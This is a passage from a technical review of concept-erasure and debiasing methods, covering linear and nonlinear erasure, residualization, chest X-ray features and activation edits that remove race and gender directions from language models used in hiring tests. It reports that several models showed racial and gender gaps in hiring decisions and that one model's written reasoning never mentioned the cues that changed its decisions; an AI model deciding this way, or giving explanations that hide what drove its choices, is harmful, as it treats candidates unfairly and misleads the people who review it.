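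In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from that code. The decoder receives the protected attribute separately, so the code does not need to contain it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes any dependence between the code and the attribute. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, no predictor can recover the attribute from the code, and the code keeps as much other information as possible.

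The proof describes an ideal result, which training a real network does not guarantee. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but occupation and gender, for example, are correlated. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealized, and in their simulations small violations of it caused only small losses.

These three methods have results on the same task, removing gender from BERT representations of online biographies while preserving the person's profession:

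| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without task labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Guessing gender gives 53.5% accuracy. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little. But the autoencoder's lead is large, and it held for representations from three other language models. All the methods made gender much harder to recover than LEACE made the CelebA attributes, but they lowered profession accuracy by 6 to 26 percentage points. LEACE lowered it by only 2 points on BERT biographies.

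The most recent method returns to group averages. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) first converts each representation into many cosines of random weighted sums, which approximate a Gaussian kernel. It then averages these features for each group and projects out the main directions in which the averages differ. With only two groups and no further statistics, this is mean projection applied to the cosine features.

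KINDER can also compare more complex statistics, such as the groups' covariances. Before adding new directions, it removes the part of them that earlier directions already cover, as the Gram-Schmidt process does. The guarantee covers only the statistics the developer chose to compare, and it assumes exact averages. It becomes a guarantee of full independence if those statistics are enough to determine the groups' distributions.

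Mogharabin and colleagues also tabulate the guarantees of older methods, but they overstate LEACE's. They list it as making every linear score independent of the attribute, when it only makes each score's average equal across groups. The example with values of 0, −1 and 9 shows how much dependence can remain.

Therefore, none of these methods offers an unconditional guarantee against nonlinear models. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier kernel erasers protected poorly against kernels other than the one used to fit them. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear model without destroying useful information is infeasible unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and probes without the key would do no better than guessing even though the information was still there.

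## Debiasing classifiers for protected classes

The final layer of most neural classifiers is linear, so linear erasure is better suited to that layer than to a whole network. Evidence from biographies, photographs and X-rays indicates that removing an attribute at this layer usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but narrows the gaps between groups by very different amounts.

### Where the projection goes

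In a neural classifier, the encoder consists of every layer except the last and turns the input into a feature vector x. The final linear layer uses these features to score each output class. The projection usually goes between the encoder and the final layer, so that the final layer receives x' instead of x. If the projection came earlier, the nonlinear layers after it could recover the protected attribute from the remaining information.

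The developer first trains the whole network on its task, then runs it on data from people whose protected attribute is known and estimates the bias direction from their last-layer features. The developer then freezes the encoder and either keeps the final layer's old weights or trains new ones on the features with the bias direction projected out.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) compares the two options on short online biographies from 28 professions. The gap in the table is the difference between the true-positive rates for men and women. The true-positive rate is the share of a profession's members whom the classifier identifies correctly.

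| Edit | Accuracy, old weights | Gap, old weights | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |

With the old weights, SAL (which is mean projection when there are two groups) lowered accuracy by three points, while LEACE barely lowered it. Retraining eliminated that difference but also brought back some of the bias that LEACE had removed, probably because the new weights relied more on proxies that remained after the edit.

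Neither edit closed even 15% of the gap. One likely reason is that both equalize the averages of men and women over all biographies, while the gap is measured within each profession.

### Predicting occupation with INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues adapted INLP, which projects out one gender probe after another, to this problem. They trained each probe only on people from one randomly chosen profession, so the projection also removed gender differences within professions.

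Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on 393,423 of the biographies. They represented each biography as word counts, as a sum of fastText word vectors or as BERT features, and trained a linear classifier on each type of representation. In the version of the dataset that *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes, 46.3% of the people are women, and always guessing "professor" would be right 30% of the time.

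The overall gap is the root mean square of the true-positive gaps for each profession, which gives large gaps more weight. For example, two professions with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 have an overall gap of 0.22.

| | Word counts | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes removed | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
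| Gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation with share of women, before | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Correlation with share of women, after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for fastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. With BERT, it removed up to 300 of the 768 dimensions, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

The last two rows show the correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women in it. Before the edit, the more women a profession had, the more the classifier favored women when identifying its members. The obvious alternative to INLP is to delete names and pronouns from the text. The dataset's creators had tried that with word vectors and got a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.425 for INLP.

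With word counts, each weight belongs to one word, so the effect of the edit is easy to inspect. The weights of "ms", "mr", "his" and "her" changed most. The weights of some words with no apparent link to gender also changed a lot, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to chance correlations in the data.

They also ran a controlled experiment on tweets to see how the performance lost by debiasing depends on the link between the protected attribute and the task. The classifier had to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the protected attribute was race, which they inferred from the tweet's dialect (African American or Standard American English). They kept the numbers of each dialect and each sentiment equal, but varied the share of African American English among the happy tweets and made the opposite change among the sad ones.

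| Share among happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

At 80%, the gap fell by two-thirds, but accuracy dropped to 67% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Some of that loss is intended, since the original classifier's accuracy rises with the imbalance, which suggests that it was using dialect as a clue to sentiment. But accuracy after the edit is well below the 76% that the original classifier reached on balanced data, where dialect was no help, so the edit seems to have removed information about sentiment itself too.

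The benefit also varies between models. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) compares INLP, SAL and a third projection method on biographies in several languages. SAL did best on large language models, but the reported average bias reductions are small, at 2.4% for a multilingual version of BERT and 0.6% for Mistral.

### Bias directions from class averages in images

Estimating a bias direction is harder when the protected attribute is correlated with the class. CIFAR-10S, an image dataset built to study this problem, uses color as the protected attribute. In five of its ten object and animal classes, 95% of the training images are gray, and in the other five, 95% are in color.

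The difference between the average features of color and gray images would mostly reflect what the images show. Suppose gray cats have features (0, 0), gray trucks have (4, 0), and color adds (0, 1) to either. If 95% of the gray images are cats and 95% of the color images are trucks, the gray average is (0.2, 0) and the color average is (3.8, 1). Their difference, (3.6, 1), points mainly from cats to trucks, so projecting it out would remove most of what separates the two classes. Within each class, the difference is (0, 1), which is the effect of color alone.

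In *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*, Thong and Snoek (2021) compute this difference separately for each class. They take the top principal component of the differences as the bias direction and project it out of the features.

The principal component step has a weakness because standard software first subtracts the average, which here is the difference that all classes share. In the toy example, both class differences are (0, 1), so nothing would remain to analyze. Averaging the class differences instead would give the right direction.

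Removing the direction (0, 1) still leaves the gray and color averages 3.6 apart, because trucks are mostly in color. The features are not linearly guarded, so a probe can still guess color from the type of object. The edit helps more with equalized odds, which compares groups within a class, than with demographic parity.

Thong and Snoek also trained a separate final layer for each value of the attribute. For a new image, they added the two layers' predictions, so they did not need to know the image's attribute value. They tested the full method on the CelebA photographs, with gender as the protected attribute and 34 other labels to predict. Precision in the table is mean average precision, with men and women weighted equally, and the gaps are in percentage points.

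| Method | Precision | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 74.7 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial training | 71.9 | 23.7 | 28.7 |
| Separate final layers | 75.4 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| Thong and Snoek's full method | 75.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Adversarial training, which penalizes a network if a second network can recover the attribute from its features, did worse than no debiasing. The full method did far better, but it also changed how the final layers compute their scores, so the projection accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-10S, separate final layers alone reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 13.1 points to 1.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.8.

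Thong and Snoek measured one effect of the projection by itself, using a skewness score that is high when one direction dominates the differences between class averages. Projection lowered the score from 1.87 to 0.54. This is weak evidence, because removing the dominant direction lowers such a score almost automatically.

Developers can also encourage perpendicular directions during training. *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization* (David, Liu and Fong, 2020) adds a penalty for any overlap between the direction of the protected attribute and the directions of the classes. The tests used pictures of scenes with a truck or a zebra pasted in. When the pasted object was correlated with one type of scene, the penalty reduced the gap in true-positive rates about as well as adversarial training did. When five or seven types of scene always came with the same object,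 the penalty helped little or not at all. On real photographs of men and women, the improvement was within the margin of error.

### Race and age in face features

In *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) removed the effects of race and age from a network that predicts a person's sex from a photograph. The network's AUROC fell only from 0.831 to 0.826.

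To do this, they compressed the network's 2,048 last-layer features to 32 and fitted a new logistic regression to them, constraining its predicted probabilities to be uncorrelated with age and with each racial category. They did not project the features. After accounting for age, being Indian instead of Asian multiplied the predicted odds of one sex by 0.54 before the correction and by 1.01 afterward.

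The constraint applies to probabilities because logistic regression passes its linear score through an S-shaped curve, so groups with the same average score can have different average probabilities. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0, while a quarter of group B has 3 and the rest have −1. Both groups' scores average 0, but the average probability is 0.50 in A and 0.44 in B. Rügamer and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier for pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The coefficient for Black patients was −0.483 originally, −0.117 after an edit that corrected only the linear score, and −0.001 with the constraint on probabilities.

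For the face classifier, Rügamer and colleagues report average predictions but not error rates by race. They mention earlier evidence that such classifiers are biased against Black women, but their test does not show whether the correction helped them. If the share of women in the photographs differs between racial groups, forcing the average predictions to match could add errors.

### Residualization and a four-person example

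Residualization was the edit that corrected only the linear score. It treats a single feature as a column vector, with one entry per person, and makes it perpendicular to the column that records the protected attribute, rather than removing a direction from one person's features. If both columns average zero, perpendicular means uncorrelated.

Suppose that two women, Ana and Bea, and two men, Carl and Dan, have these features:

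| Person | Original | After projection | After residualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 2) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| Bea | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |
| Carl | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) | (1, 2) |
| Dan | (−3, −3) | (0.6, −1.2) | (−1, −2) |

For projection, the bias direction is the women's average, (2, 1), minus the men's, (−2, −1), which gives (4, 2). Projecting out this direction puts all four people on one line.

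Residualization applies the projection formula to columns instead of rows. Let p = (1, 1, −1, −1) record gender. The column for the first feature is (3, 1, −1, −3). Its dot product with p is 8, and p·p is 4, so subtracting 2p leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). The column for the second feature is (2, 0, 1, −3). Its dot product with p is 4, so subtracting p leaves (1, −1, 2, −2).

Both edits give men and women the same average, (0, 0). Residualization changes the data less and keeps two dimensions. A nonlinear model could still identify gender after either edit. After residualization, for instance, the men's second feature is twice their first, while the women's two features are equal.

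The two operations give different results for a new person with features (1, 0). Projection gives (0.2, −0.4) regardless of gender. Residualization subtracts the average of the person's own group, which gives (−1, −1) for a woman and (3, 1) for a man. It equalizes the groups by giving different values to people whose original features were identical, so a classifier that adds the two features would score this woman −2 and this man 4.

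### Residualization with adjustable strength

*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) applies residualization to tables of personal data. When there are several protected attributes, the method first uses the Gram-Schmidt process to make the attribute columns perpendicular to one another, then subtracts from each feature its components along those columns.

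In linear regression, the residualized features provably get the same weights as the original features would if the regression also included the protected attributes. This explains why residualization works better than deleting the attribute. If gender is deleted, the weights on features correlated with it absorb its effect. Including gender prevents this, and residualization produces the same weights without using gender as a predictor. The resulting predictions are uncorrelated with the attribute.

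A setting λ controls the strength of the edit. If x is the original column and r the residualized one, the edited column is

r + λ(x − r)

Setting λ = 0 makes the feature uncorrelated with the attribute, and λ = 1 leaves it unchanged. In the example, Ana's first feature is 3 before residualization and 1 after, so λ = 0.5 gives 2.

This setting keeps its effect when someone retrains the classifier, unlike partial projection. It moves the groups closer together without reducing the spread within them, so retraining cannot undo it with larger weights. If two equally large, normally distributed groups start two standard deviations apart, λ = 0.5 puts them one standard deviation apart and lowers the accuracy of the best linear probe from 84% to 69%.

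In a simulation by He and colleagues, one group made up 76.2% of the people who received one prediction and 36.5% of those who received the other. Full residualization changed these shares to 62.7% and 52.9%, and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.1%.

"Removing a Bias Direction from Learned Representations by Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization" tests its method on three standard datasets, covering credit, reoffending and income. For a given level of fairness, its models were generally more accurate than those of earlier methods. The results were less clear-cut when debiasing was applied at full strength. On the credit data, logistic regression reached 74% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome and 78% for one earlier method. On the income data, it matched the best earlier method at 84%.

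Nonlinear models could still leak the protected attribute. On the income data, He and colleagues recovered it with 73% accuracy from the predictions of a nonlinear support vector machine and 72% from those of a random forest, compared with 67% for guessing. With logistic regression, they did no better than guessing.

### Chest X-rays

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* applies residualization to the features that three pretrained models compute from chest X-rays in two US hospital collections. The protected attributes are age, sex and race.

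With the strongest model, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. Its average AUROC over 14 labels, mostly diseases, fell from 0.789 to 0.778. The largest drop was for "No Finding" (the scan looks normal), from 0.801 to 0.770. The other models lost almost nothing on average, and one improved from 0.710 to 0.723 on the second collection.

Regressing the disease scores on the protected attributes gave coefficients of exactly zero after the edit. The researchers had residualized the test scans using the test patients' own attributes, which would make the coefficients zero for any data, so the result is not evidence of how well the method works.

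Differences in performance between groups are better evidence. These shrank in most cases but did not disappear. In one group, for example, the AUROC for pleural effusion was 12.5% below the overall figure before the edit and 7.8% below afterward.

A hospital would find this procedure hard to use, because it estimates the attributes' effects afresh from each batch of new patients. If the batch is a single patient, the patient's own attributes explain each feature perfectly, so every feature becomes zero and no information is left. The same happens to a batch of one woman and one man when sex is the protected attribute, because each person is their own group's average. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the procedure works even for a single patient, though with unreliable estimates.

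The hospital could instead estimate the effects once, from training data, and subtract them from each new patient's features, but it would still need to know the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers suggest correcting the weights of the disease classifier using training data that includes these attributes. The corrected classifier then needs only the patient's image.

They also argue that if a protected attribute does improve a diagnosis, it should enter the model as a separate predictor. Doctors could then see how much it contributes, which they cannot do when the attribute is hidden among a thousand image features.

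### Which labels are needed, and when

| Method | Needed to fit the edit | Needed for each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, LEACE, ordinary INLP | Protected attribute | Nothing extra |
| INLP within professions, class-average directions | Protected attribute and task label | Nothing extra |
| Constrained final layer | Protected attribute and task label | Nothing extra |
| Residualization | Protected attribute | Protected attribute |

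The last row describes a serious practical obstacle. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* that privacy concerns, legal restrictions and gaps in data collection often make protected attributes unavailable. Even where an organization may collect them for an audit, using them in each decision goes further because the score then depends explicitly on the person's group.

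Shao and colleagues tried to avoid using the labels during fitting as well. Their task was to predict whether readers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find an answer helpful. In place of protected-attribute labels, they used the descriptions that users write about themselves. Their method finds the directions along which an answer's features vary together with those of its author's description, and projects out the top 50.

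They compared this with SAL, which uses the actual labels, and with removing 50 random directions. The table shows differences in true-positive rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

| Attribute and site | No edit | Random directions | SAL with labels | Self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
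| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

For country on Stack Overflow, self-descriptions worked better than labels, but accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%, while with SAL it fell only to 66.8%. The comparison is uneven because SAL removed far fewer directions. For country on the English site and gender on Super User, neither method did much better than removing random directions. The gender labels are also rough, since Shao and colleagues inferred them from users' display names.

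Without any protected-class labels, a developer could not have known that the edit succeeded on Stack Overflow but failed on the English site. A developer can fit an edit without these labels, but needs them for at least a sample of people to check whether it worked.

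## Removing race and gender directions inside large language models

A developer who edits the features entering a classifier's last layer can retrain that layer with little compute. Inside a large language model, dozens of layers may follow the edit, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. The edit therefore has to remove race or gender information while leaving vectors that the later layers can still use without retraining.

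### Many layers, many tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, has 18 layers, so a résumé of 1,000 tokens produces 18,000 activations, each with 2,048 numbers.

Removing the gender direction from one token at one layer is often not enough, because later layers can reintroduce gender information from other tokens, such as pronouns. The usual solution is to remove the direction from every token at every layer.

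Individual tokens are also hard to label. A biography can be labeled by its author's gender, but there is no clear way to decide whether the token "managed" in a woman's résumé counts as female. Developers therefore usually label whole texts and average the activations within each group.

### A hiring test with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such an edit on hiring decisions. They added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman to 111 résumés for information technology jobs. The model read one résumé at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. Because the groups had the same résumés, any difference in interview rates came from the names and pronouns.

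Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. The instructions seemed to work when the prompts were otherwise plain, and the average race gap in the open models stayed below 2 percentage points.

The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include: a company's name, job locations and text from its careers page, sometimes with an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Average gaps reached 12 points, and some single instructions gave gaps of about 15 points. Any bias these details produced favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

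Meta's careers page, one of those the researchers used, includes praise for varied backgrounds, which might explain the direction of the gaps. But GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of similar size after the researchers deleted those passages.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in the explanations. In one case, the model called a candidate's government experience transferable when the name was Tamika Williams, but cited the same experience as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

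### A direction from synthetic text

To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used short, machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, not the résumés. For each layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens, separately for the two groups, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Divide each entry of the difference by that entry's standard deviation, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives u.
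3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u.
4. While the model runs, set every token's component along u to that midpoint, which is the affine edit described earlier.

They report that the scaling in step 2 helped the Gemma-3 models keep their general abilities, probably because a few entries in an activation can be far larger and noisier than the rest. Without the scaling, those entries would dominate the direction.

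The scaling has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Linear guardedness requires removing the unscaled difference between the group averages, and the scaled direction usually differs from it. In the earlier example, with a mean difference of (1, 2) and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the scaled direction is (1, 1). Removing it leaves a difference of (−0.5, 0.5), about 32% of the original length, and a retrained linear probe would still be right 59% of the time.

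Karvonen and Marks wanted fairer decisions from a fixed model, so race or gender information that only a new probe can find matters less to them. But we can't tell from the model's decisions alone that the information is gone. Simai and colleagues found this when they tried to switch the gender encoded in Llama-2-7B's activations. Matching group averages made the model prefer words of the new gender in 81.4% of cases, yet new probes recovered the original gender with 93.8% accuracy.

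### What the edit achieved

The table gives race gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers are gaps in favor of Black candidates. The last column is the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Plain prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
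| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit also reduced the largest average race gap from 5.7 points to 0.6 in the tests with General Motors' careers page and the top-10% rule. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps across all their tests were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

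Those limits apply to averages over the four instructions. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points with one instruction, and Mistral favored White candidates by 3.2 points with another. Each group had only about 222 résumés, so a few changed decisions can produce a gap of this size. But an employer will normally use one prompt, so it cannot count on errors in different directions to cancel.

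The edit can also raise or lower the overall acceptance rate. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit and 67% of both afterward. Mistral's rates fell from 34% and 46% to 33% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain why Gemma-3 12B ended up well above both of its original rates. The edit seems to have made that model more likely to accept candidates of either race. With plain prompts, the average acceptance rate of the four models changed by no more than 1.8 points.

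### Why zeroing broke some models

Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the components to zero. This worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. The researchers suspect this happened because Gemma-3 has unusually large activations.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose one group's component along u averages 499, the other's averages 501, and the rest of the vector has length 500. Setting the component to the midpoint, 500, moves a typical vector by about 1, while zeroing it moves the vector by about 500. These models also rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them. Zeroing shortens the vector from about 707 to 500, so the rescaling leaves everything else in it 41% larger than it would otherwise be. The next layer receives an input unlike any in its training, and the same thing happens at every later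 layer.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives the same general explanation, that zeroing the component along a direction removes the linear information but may leave the vector at a meaningless point, and some models then produce nonsense.

In an earlier experiment on race, Nguyen and Tan (2025) compared the two edits directly in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B Instruct decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. They estimated a race subspace with distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace where copying one applicant's component into another applicant's vector changes the decision as if the names had been swapped.

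They then edited the last token's vector at one layer by setting its component in the subspace to either the average over applicants or zero. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the decisions across the four races and multiplied it by 100. They averaged the results to get a bias score, which can range from 0 to 50.

| Task | Edit | Bias score | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted |
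|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | None | 13.5 | 49.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions | Average | 5.8 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions | Zero | 2.6 | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| Hiring | None | 8.6 | 62.0% | 69.5% |
| Hiring | Average | 5.3 | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Hiring | Zero | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing the subspace was the better edit for admissions. For hiring, it made the model reject everyone, which produces a perfect bias score even though the model is then useless. The subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and zeroing 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone in both tasks. Much of the damage therefore comes from removing a quarter of the vector's dimensions, whatever they encode.

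In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Many units in such networks are often exactly zero, so zero may be closer to their usual activations. For language models, the evidence favors a reference value near the usual activations, though Karvonen and Marks call their zeroing tests preliminary and give no scores for them.

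### Removing race and gender together

The published formula subtracts the race and gender corrections from the same original vector. Karvonen and Marks describe no step that makes the two directions perpendicular, so the edit removes both exactly only if they are already perpendicular.

Let c be the cosine between the race and gender directions. After the edit, the component along the race direction equals the race midpoint minus c times the original gender component's deviation from the gender midpoint. Unless c is zero, the race component still varies with gender when it should be constant, and the gender component varies with race in the same way.

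For example, let the race direction be (1, 0, 0) with a midpoint of 1, and the gender direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) with a midpoint of 2. The activation (3, 4, 1) has components of 3 and 5, so the formula gives

(3, 4, 1) − 2(1, 0, 0) − 3(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 1.6, 1)

The new components are −0.8 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 2. The Gram-Schmidt process would replace the gender direction with (0, 1, 0) and its midpoint with (2 − 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 1.75. Setting the first two entries to 1 and 1.75 gives (1, 1.75, 1), whose components along the original directions are 1 and 2.

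How much this matters depends on the cosine between the race and gender directions, which the paper does not report. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but race and gender directions estimated from the same set of scenarios could overlap more. The small remaining gaps suggest that the overlap did little harm in these tests. The correction requires almost no computation, though, and it becomes more important when a developer adds directions for age, disability or religion.

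### Colleges as a racial cue

Karvonen and Marks tested a cue that survives anonymization by adding membership in a college's alumni network to résumés without names. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. Georgetown and Emory are in the same two cities as Howard and Morehouse and have broadly comparable standing.

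With Meta's details in the prompt, all four models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average. The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models. It slightly overcorrected Gemma-3 12B, which went from favoring these candidates by 7.6 points to favoring the others by 2.1.

The race direction came from texts that did not use these alumni affiliations as the cue. It still worked here, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and encoded it much as they encode race from a name. The colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus, so an affiliation could be a legitimate signal as well.

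### Do the directions carry over to other prompts?

The success with résumés contrasts with Nguyen and Tan's earlier findings. Their race subspace from admissions still worked in hiring, where averaging it cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. But it failed when they presented the same kind of applicant as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, and the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the race subspace reduced bias, but so did averaging the entire vector, so there is little reason to credit the subspace in particular. Results were even weaker for a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B.

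Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks removed one direction per attribute, at every layer and token, from models about ten times as large. Nguyen and Tan removed hundreds of dimensions from the last token, where the model is about to answer. Their search also rewards any subspace that changes the answer in the right way, so the subspace it found may encode both race and part of how the model says yes or no to a particular prompt. Neither paper reports an experiment that varies these factors one at a time.

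Perfect separation of groups in synthetic text is not enough to show that a direction is good. Hai and Li found near-perfect probe scores on matched pairs, but the groups were typically 8 to 40 standard deviations apart. At such distances, a mediocre direction can score as well as a good one. Testing the edit on realistic résumés, as Karvonen and Marks did, is much more informative.

Race may also be harder to capture in one direction than it appears from Karvonen and Marks's results. They compared only Black and White candidates, and more groups can require more directions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread over many internal units, and that models differ in whether they emphasize geography, language, culture or history.

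### Alignment training and the direction of bias

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) traced the bias in favor of Black and female candidates largely to alignment training. In this stage, which comes after pre-training, developers train a model to follow instructions and human norms.

The study covered 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status, 70,800 times in all. The 20 models with alignment training selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants.

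In ten comparisons of a model before and after alignment training, the training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage of disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

Much of the amplification described in the title, however, may come from the models learning to do the task at all. Before alignment training, they barely responded to anything in the résumés. The training also multiplied the weight of education by 4.5 and of work experience by 4.3. The gender and race effects grew only a little faster than the effect of education, and the disability penalty grew more slowly.

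Wang and colleagues also measured activations in Olmo-3-32B, an open model, before and after alignment training. They changed one demographic label in the prompt and measured how far the last token's activation moved along the direction that separates the two possible answers. In early layers, the training made almost no difference to this movement. By the last layer, it had shifted it by 0.44 in favor of Black candidates and 0.27 in favor of women, but by 0.08 against disabled candidates.

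Training changes how demographic labels affect later layers, so removing directions estimated before a round of training may not work afterward.

Forced choices between two candidates can also create false gaps. In 41,717 such comparisons, Chen and Xiao found that format and position effects alone produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, below the four-fifths threshold. Wang and colleagues randomized the candidates' order and found no significant position effect, so this problem probably does not explain their main results.

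Removing race and gender directions probably would not fix the disability penalty, which needs its own direction and test. The penalty might even get worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias in a language model can increase others.

### Newer models and other hiring systems

Audits of newer models mostly confirm the direction of the bias but find smaller gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

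The prompts for GPT-5.4-mini gave the firm, job title and location but no company culture text or strict quota. Karvonen and Marks found little bias under similarly plain conditions in models that became biased once they added details, so finding little bias here does not show how GPT-5.4-mini would behave in an employer's actual system.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a modified version of the Karvonen and Marks task with three smaller models and found no significant hiring gaps by race or gender. They also estimated an "expertise" direction inside the models by subtracting the average activation for novices' statements from that for experts' statements. Candidates' components along this direction did differ by race and gender.

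Adding the direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. The direction therefore affects decisions, and the hidden differences could matter under another prompt, but the experiment did not show that they do. Fuentes and Mueller did not remove any demographic direction, so their study is not a replication of the edit. The edit's results cover four open models from 2024 and early 2025. The edit requires access to a model's activations, which outside users of closed models such as GPT-4o do not have.

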